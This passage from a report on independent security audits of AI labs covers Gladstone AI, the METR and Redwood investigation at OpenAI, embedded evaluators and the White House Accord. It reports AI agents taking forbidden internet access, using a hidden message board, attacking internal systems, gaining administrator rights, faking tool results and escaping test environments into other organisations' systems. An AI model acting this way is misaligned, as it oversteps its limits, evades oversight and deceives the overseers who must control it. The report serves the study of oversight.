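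But the authors could protect their sources and still let someone check their work. They could show the unredacted evidence to a few officials with clearances, who could publish a short judgement of how well it supports the claims. The authors told Perrigo that an unredacted copy of the report had circulated inside the White House. The White House didn't comment, so the public doesn't know whether anyone there tested the claims.

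The choice of interviewees is another problem, even with 200 of them. Suppose that 100 of Tarnwick's 1,000 employees think its security is poor, and that one in ten of these critics would talk to an investigator, compared with one in a hundred of the other employees. The investigator would then interview ten critics and nine others, and could truthfully report that most interviewees were worried, even though 90 percent of the staff were not.

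Jeremie Harris told GZERO Media that the firm had also sought out executives and people sceptical of AI risk, which would help to correct this. Harris and Harris quote a former OpenAI researcher who said the company's board only pretended to oversee it, and add that some current employees disagreed. They disclose that their summary of researchers' fears about losing control of AI comes from discussions with 12 current or former lab researchers. They found no difference between those with a financial interest in a lab and those without, but with 12 people they could have missed quite a large one.

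The bias in the sample matters less for specific claims. If one employee correctly says that anybody at the company can copy the weights, the weakness exists even if 999 colleagues have never noticed it. The investigator has to find out whether the employee is right, and interviewing more people may not help.

#### Money and politics

Gladstone also recommends services that firms like it sell. The 2024 plan calls for more AI training for officials, which was the firm's main business. The 2025 report recommends using outside experts for security tests, and offers readers further information or briefings in four places.

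Those offers have an innocent explanation, since the authors couldn't publish the redacted details and could only explain them in private. Gladstone, a four-person company, also wouldn't earn anything from many of the recommendations. It can't manufacture transformers or run penetration tests for the NSA, and the limit on training would have hurt an industry in which the brothers had friends. Their financial interest is a good reason to get a second opinion on how urgent the danger is, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

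Another concern was that Beall had left Gladstone before the action plan became public to start Americans for AI Safety, a political action committee that hoped to raise millions of dollars and get an AI safety law passed by the end of 2024. The committee launched the day TIME revealed the plan. Beall shared a news story about it and wrote that safeguards were needed "before we get an AI 9/11", according to VentureBeat.

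A co-author of government-funded research was therefore already campaigning for laws on the same subject when the research came out. He was entitled to do so, and he may have started the committee because of what he had learned. But the timing made it easier for opponents to dismiss the plan as a campaign document, and harder for the State Department, which had paid for it, to use it as neutral advice.

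The firm's best defence is that it reached people the government hadn't. Harris and Harris say that some labs pass information to officials only through their policy teams, and that dozens of people in the labs and in government had complained about this. An official who heard only from the policy team might never learn that engineers had reported a dangerous flaw and been ignored. A small outside firm with friends in the industry had an advantage over a federal agency in hearing such reports.

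### Why these were investigations and not audits

An assessor of lab security needs access to private evidence, skill in attack and defence, independence, a stated standard and a way to get problems fixed. Gladstone had some access, skill and independence, but very little in the way of a stated standard or a means of getting problems fixed.

Gladstone had unusual but patchy access. It visited a data centre and a lab, where a researcher took Jeremie Harris aside and urged him to recommend nationalizing frontier research. It doesn't report examining a developer's access records or testing its controls. The former special forces operators contributed expertise in sabotage, and Gladstone also interviewed former government hackers. Gladstone was independent of the labs in that they weren't paying for a favourable verdict, but it depended on government customers and on personal contacts inside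 the labs.

Neither report grades any developer against a standard. Harris and Harris say that a superintelligence project would almost certainly need SL5, which no developer has reached, so every lab fails. A lab that had spent heavily on security would get no credit for it, and a customer couldn't use the report to choose between two suppliers. Harris and Harris also seldom name the labs they criticize, so a careless company could assume they meant a competitor.

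The two alleged flaws at OpenAI illustrate what an audit would add. An auditor who heard the former researcher's story would ask the company for its record of reported flaws and check when staff reported and fixed each one. She would try to copy a harmless file by the same route. Then she would search the access logs for anyone who had used the route before, give OpenAI a chance to explain, and compare the time taken to fix the flaws with the time the standard allowed. Months later she would check that the fixes still worked. She might find that the story was wrong, or that the flaws had been worse than the researcher knew.

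Harris and Harris could only report what he had told them and what they inferred from it. They had no power to demand the records or order a repair. They also reported that most American frontier labs had improved their security somewhat since the 2024 plan, but they offered no evidence that the plan was the reason.

Audits can miss problems too, because an auditor usually checks what the standard requires. Someone with a list of controls for protecting weights might have overlooked the component that worried the special forces operator. An investigator can follow an unexpected lead, and an auditor can then establish whether it is true. The government could have used Gladstone's reports to decide where to send auditors first, but it had no regular programme of security audits.

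### What became of the advice

By autumn 2026, the United States had no legal limit on the computing power used to train a model and no federal agency that licensed frontier development. Developers could still publish their models' weights. The State Department didn't answer when TIME asked whether the bureau had added AI to its list of risks.

Allen said in 2024 that only an outside shock was likely to change the government's mind about limiting training. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was arguably such a shock. The administration responded with a task force and an incident reporting system, somewhat like the task force and warning system in the 2024 plan, but it didn't restrict training.

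Later policy has matched the second report's advice more closely. NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June 2026, offers willing companies the same kinds of security help that Harris and Harris had recommended 14 months earlier. But RAND, Aschenbrenner and others had called for similar help, so the resemblance isn't evidence that Gladstone persuaded anyone.

The brothers promoted the second report in interviews. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Securing Superintelligence*, they said the problem is very hard because people may not be able to control a superintelligence, and because the United States can't rely on an agreement with China that it has no way to verify. They complained that people who take one of these difficulties seriously tend to dismiss the other.

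Their host, Nathan Labenz, praised the research but drew a different lesson from it. He thought fixing so many weaknesses would require too much secrecy and concentrate too much power. He would rather try to rebuild trust with China, even if the chances were poor.

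## Private auditors and evaluators inside the companies

Gladstone AI had to rely on what insiders chose to tell it. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let three outside researchers into its offices and gave them records of what its agents had done. Unlike Gladstone, they could check what they were told, but OpenAI had a large say in what they examined and published.

### Six days at OpenAI

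OpenAI had announced it would work with METR on an outside assessment of the models' behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The two organisations agreed on terms on 29 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR began work that evening with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit.

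METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a visit to OpenAI that was planned for two days. When the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They published their findings on 26 August, four weeks after they started. METR took no payment but used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000, which is more than the State Department paid for Gladstone's action plan.

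OpenAI searched for signs of the intrusion and first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which record an agent's actions and reasoning. Investigators who see only the records a company picks can't tell what it left out. By the third visit they had about 1,300 transcripts, most of which OpenAI had found with a simple search for agents that used the unauthorized message board.

METR then tested whether this larger set was complete by choosing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its set had written well over 95 percent of the relevant messages, although many transcripts were missing small pieces. A security auditor could similarly choose 100 file transfers at random from a company's network records and check that each one appears in the company's access log.

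OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. OpenAI allowed 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning in the published report, while the private version had more than 100. METR stated at the top that, except where the text said otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions. In June, by contrast, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve an entire post about GPT-5.6 Sol, as METR (2026) disclosed in the post.

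METR also admitted that, while drafting, its researchers were aware their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their judgement calls. They stand by their conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but it shows that even an unpaid assessor risks losing future invitations.

### What the investigators could not check

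The day before it reached the agreement with OpenAI, METR described what a full independent investigation would need, but it got only part of this.

| What METR wanted | What it got at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model behind about 95 percent of the agents |
| Complete transcripts or working copies of the test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
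| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Nothing, since the origin of the behaviour in training was out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the internal model, and said that even its own researchers couldn't use it. This was a sensible way to contain the model, but it meant nobody outside the company could try to reproduce what it had done.

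METR and Redwood assessed how the agents behaved, but the agreed scope left out most of what an assessor of lab security would want to know. It excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, and how well the company investigated and repaired it. The scope also ended on 13 July, although agents kept attacking OpenAI's internal systems until 19 July.

The best public evidence on containment comes from OpenAI itself. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discloses that in late May one of the company's teams noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was. They had the affected system repaired and rebuilt, and the tests resumed. An auditor would have asked who received the May report and why it went no further.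 Outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped OpenAI validate its account, but METR did not see it before publication and had no mandate to check it.

The investigators also had far more material than three people could read, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They gave most of the reading to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that had also supplied about 5 percent of the attackers. The agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, but they overlooked a large amount of data in one case and invented differences between two datasets in another. METR noticed no deliberate lies but wasn't confident that it would have caught them. It could have used a rival company's model for a second reading, but only if OpenAI had let that model read its secrets.

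The attackers might also have altered the evidence. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored it. METR thinks they probably didn't change the messages but can't rule it out. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained tool results that agents had successfully faked, mostly as small experiments. A developer that wants a trustworthy investigation after the next incident needs to keep copies of its logs where its agents can't reach them.

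### Who assesses the assessor

An outside tester can also be involved in a security incident. Meta's and Google's models entered other companies' systems during tests run with Irregular, the security contractor whose chief executive, Lahav, helped write RAND's scale. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organizations' systems, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

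When a developer and a contractor run a test together and the model escapes the test environment, each has a reason to blame the other. Suppose Tarnwick, the invented developer from earlier sections, hires a firm to test its new model, and the firm forgets to close a network connection. The model uses that connection to get into a hospital's computers. The firm could write an accurate report about how dangerous the model is without mentioning the open connection. Tarnwick might also prefer this report, because a careless test would embarrass it more than a powerful model would.

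It would be reasonable to bar anyone who helped build or run a test environment from investigating its failure. METR documented the Hugging Face incident and, by early October, was also investigating Anthropic's incidents, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. But METR also evaluates OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and needs both companies' cooperation to do it. AI evaluation is a small field, so a complete outsider may be hard to find.

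Financial auditors faced a similar problem after the accounting scandal at Enron, and in 2002 Congress created a board to inspect the firms that audit public companies. No equivalent federal body inspects AI evaluators. METR partly makes up for this by publishing its methods and mistakes, but another researcher can't repeat the work without OpenAI's permission, because the transcripts are still private.

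### Evaluators with a desk in the building

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators would have continuing access, whereas the METR and Redwood team had to negotiate each visit.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for placing evaluators inside AI companies. Apollo studies whether models secretly work against their developers. Outsiders used to test a finished model shortly before release, when the developer may already have been using it internally for a long time. Such a test couldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came mainly from a model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. Much of the risk also depends on a company's monitoring and procedures, which a tester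 can't see by questioning the model. And a model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. The company was also using SecureBio, which specializes in biological threats, and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

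OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces many of the terms:

- Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. They will test four claims, among them that training gave the models no incentive to subvert their developer and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any attempt.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR can set its own priorities within that run.
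- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research group, is the fourth.

Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. OpenAI gives each assessor access to what its evaluation needs, whereas an employee can usually look around more freely. He also thinks Goodfire's role resembles contract work. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but the possibility of another offer gives Goodfire a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

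OpenAI says its first assessments focus on alignment, meaning whether models do what their developers intend, and on safeguards during training and internal use. The assessments are therefore relevant to containment, but neither Apollo's four claims nor METR's review of the training run covers whether a spy or a dishonest engineer could copy the weights.

Security wouldn't be hard to add to embedded evaluations. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that a developer state its safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or disprove them in public reports. Tarnwick might claim that nobody can copy its weights without a second person's approval. An evaluator with an ordinary employee's login could try to copy a harmless file the same size as the weights, ask the five people with the most access to try as well, and search the past year's records for copies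 that only one person approved. Any copy made without a second person's approval would disprove the claim, but finding none would leave some doubt because another route might exist.

#### The evaluator as an insider

Each evaluator is one more person who could leak or steal what the company is trying to protect. OpenAI's assessors can receive source code, training data and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). If each of the four assessors sent six people who needed to work freely with the weights, they would take up 24 of the 50 places RAND would allow in an isolated room at SL3. A foreign intelligence service might also find a small nonprofit easier to infiltrate than OpenAI.

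The companies see this risk mainly in commercial terms. People who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said the companies worry that evaluators could take secrets to competitors. The precautions under discussion included having lab employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. The second seems reasonable for individuals, but applying it to whole organizations would force METR to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI. Having an employee watch is more of a problem, because someone who wants to tell evaluators about a security lapse is unlikely to do so in front of a colleague assigned to watch them.

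A company can manage most of these risks. It can give evaluators the same background checks as its own staff, let them run approved tests on the weights without being able to read the raw file, and log what they do. Many security checks don't require the weights, since an auditor can learn from the records who has access.

#### Who edits the report

Amodei had said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Reuters' sources said that, as of 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication, though one source thought Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

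Anthropic told Reuters that this description didn't fit all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before control their own methods, conclusions and publications. It keeps the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wanted only to have confidential information removed, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose any major cuts. In September it had called for assessors to control their findings and for both sides to agree on scope and access in advance.

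Under its agreement with Apollo, OpenAI may ask for cuts to protect confidential information, even if they remove evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the cuts affect its conclusions. It can't publish something it learned only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so.

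The rule about employees keeps out gossip, which was a weakness of Gladstone's report. The rule also matters more for security than for most subjects. If an engineer tells Apollo that managers ignored a warning about access to the weights, the only record may be a message that Apollo has no right to see. Readers of the published report might then learn that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement, but they would have to guess what the statement was.

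Employees must also feel safe talking to evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. A developer could reduce this fear by giving staff a written right to answer an evaluator's questions, with a list of the few things they must not disclose.

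Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI employee, doubts that AI companies need special treatment. She points out that assessors examine nuclear and aircraft systems even though the firms that make them also care about their intellectual property. Unlike embedded evaluators, however, regulators in those industries can insist on access.

### The White House Accord

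On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino describes four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems.
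3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the arrangement and receives the reports.

This structure is familiar from banking and accounting. The fourth layer is probably the most useful. In 2023 OpenAI's executives told the board about the hacker in the staff forum, but a committee with its own auditor would have been better able to ask whether the company had fixed the weakness.

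The monitoring covers the cyber, biological and chemical dangers of models, and the ban on unintended hacking is a containment measure. The list doesn't include theft of weights or training methods, so a company could meet the requirements of every layer while its former contractors still had working passwords.

On 3 December the signatories met officials and agreed to some deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum standards for those controls and will "aim" for its board committee to have met.

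The auditor arrives a month before the minimum standards it is supposed to check. It could spend January helping to write them, but it would then be judging partly its own work. The companies may also interpret "auditor" very differently. OpenAI presents its four November agreements as fulfilling the accord, which Mowshowitz finds plausible. If they do, a four-month alignment pilot counts as an external audit.

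The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. A signatory that hired no auditor would face embarrassment and might displease the administration, whose treatment of Anthropic shows how it can act toward a company it dislikes.

Jay Clayton, who heads the Super Intelligence Force, may let the industry set up its own regulatory body for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). American stockbrokers have such a body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which can fine and expel firms and answers to a federal regulator. An AI version with those powers would be much stronger than the accord. If no regulator oversaw it, the body would resemble the industry certification that Mitch and colleagues rated medium-low for security.

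Competitors who write rules together also risk breaking competition law. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) mentions antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. An agreement to delay models until security improves might be harder to defend than one to keep weights off laptops, which seems unlikely to harm customers. The companies may therefore want explicit permission from Congress.

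### What the law requires

Illinois has gone further than the voluntary accord with a law, SB 315, that requires safety audits. Crowell & Moring contrast these audits with the plans and incident reports that other states require. The public won't necessarily learn much about theft from a safety audit unless the auditor examines how a developer guards its unreleased weights and compares the findings with the company's public claims.

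California started by adopting a process for validating AI auditors in October 2026, the subject of SB 813 and AB 1405. The original 2025 version of SB 813 would have had the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits over harm. The original AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and let people report auditors' misconduct.

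Under the first version of SB 813, developers would be tempted to choose the most lenient certifier if several approved bodies competed for customers and every certificate gave the same legal protection. The state would have to inspect the certifiers' work and withdraw approval from those that passed companies that should have failed. But the legal protection also gives developers a reason to seek an audit they might otherwise avoid.

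The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI deals with theft directly. A company that signs must set a security goal, protect its model's weights accordingly, and describe its measures to the European Commission's AI Office. It must also have independent outsiders of its choosing evaluate a dangerous model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched properly and found nobody qualified.

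Although signing the code is voluntary, the Act behind it is binding. Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the AI Office within 15 days, and the most serious within two (Fortune, 2026). The Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had reported an incident in which its agents hijacked a German wiki, but wouldn't say when the report arrived. The public therefore couldn't tell whether the company had met the deadline.

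| Arrangement | Is theft in scope? | Who picks the assessor? | Who sees the findings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | No | OpenAI | The public, after OpenAI's cuts |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Not in the assessments described for Apollo and METR | OpenAI | The public, after cuts, for Apollo; mainly OpenAI's researchers for Goodfire |
| White House Accord | Not among the listed controls | The company | The board committee |
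| European code of practice | Yes | The company, though the Commission can appoint its own experts | The AI Office; the public gets a summary at most |

Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes independent third-party evaluation. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a proposal from November 2026, would place examiners inside the companies. American bank regulators already keep teams of examiners at the largest banks. The banks pay fees to their regulator but can't choose or dismiss the examiners, which solves the problem of auditors depending on the companies that hire them.

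### The auditor's incentives

Suppose Tarnwick pays an auditor $2 million a year, and the auditor expects to keep the contract for another four years. If the auditor fails Tarnwick, the chance that Tarnwick switches to a friendlier firm rises from 10 to 60 percent. That 50-point increase puts $8 million in fees at risk, so an honest fail costs the auditor $4 million on average. If it passes Tarnwick falsely and the truth comes out, it loses $20 million of other business. The chance of exposure is one in eight, so a false pass costs it $2.5 million on average, which is less than an honest fail.

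The auditor therefore makes more money by overlooking problems, as it would at any chance of exposure below one in five. Reputation keeps auditors honest only when their mistakes become public, and the thefts that matter most here often stay secret. Tarnwick could remove most of the temptation by signing a contract it can't cancel. A public body that picked the auditor and fixed the fee would remove more of it.

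Funding arrangements vary a good deal. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, though developers supply access and computing. Anthropic pays Accenture directly and is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money, according to Tom's Guide. Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should embed at a lab they have other significant business with.

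Accenture is large enough not to need Anthropic's fee, and its specialist AI business, Faculty, is doing the work. But Accenture also sells services with Anthropic and would lose business if a bad report put customers off Claude. It has the most to gain of any assessor from Anthropic's success, yet as a new evaluator it would presumably be in the group whose reports Anthropic can approve, which would give it less freedom to publish than METR.

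Refusing payment also makes evaluators harder to fund. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need a workable way to fund themselves. A nonprofit that lives on donations can't easily hire people whom OpenAI would pay several times as much. One solution is for all the large developers to pay into a fund that assigns assessors, with each company's share fixed in advance so that it can't lower its payment by disputing a verdict.

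#### Too few auditors

CNBC describes the evaluators as a handful of small groups. Apollo's work at OpenAI, on four claims about one kind of danger, will take six people four months, or two person-years. Repeating it at all six signatories would occupy 12 specialists for a year. If a proper security audit took four times as much work, because it had to cover the nine categories of attack in RAND's catalogue, auditing all six would occupy 48 specialists for a year.

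That number is small compared with the wider security industry, where many people can test networks and inspect buildings. Fewer understand how researchers use model weights, and existing AI evaluators mostly know about models. An audit team could combine both kinds of expertise, with a firm such as CrowdStrike examining the network and METR examining the agents. But a year-end deadline encourages companies to hire whoever is available.

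Readers also need to know how thorough an audit was. Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels, a four-step scale for how much confidence an audit can give. A published level would stop a company from presenting a short visit as a year-long inspection.

#### Speed, access and secret evidence

Private assessors have been much quicker than the government. METR and Redwood went from an agreement to a published report in 28 days, while the Pentagon took nearly six years to finalize its certification scheme for contractors. METR and Redwood also published in a year when CAISI had stopped publishing. An assessor with no power over contracts or export licences also can't use a bad result to punish a company for its politics.

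Private evaluators can move quickly partly because the developer wants them there. OpenAI had publicly admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack before it invited METR, and METR's report helped show that the company was taking the matter seriously. Voluntary access works best for incidents that are already public, because a developer that had quietly lost its weights to a foreign state would have much less reason to call anyone in.

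Most private assessors also lack security clearances, so they may not know which methods a foreign intelligence service is currently using and can test only against those that have become public. If the NSA knows that a foreign service can read traffic encrypted in a certain way, an uncleared auditor might still approve a developer that relies on that encryption.

Officials could help auditors without giving all of them clearances. They could give auditors instructions based on secret intelligence without explaining the reasons, such as to fail any site that uses a particular device. Large consultancies and security firms already employ cleared people for government work, and one or two on each team could read the intelligence and choose the tests. The auditors would still need the government to tell them what to look for, and they would need the developer's permission to inspect unless a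 law gave them a right of entry.
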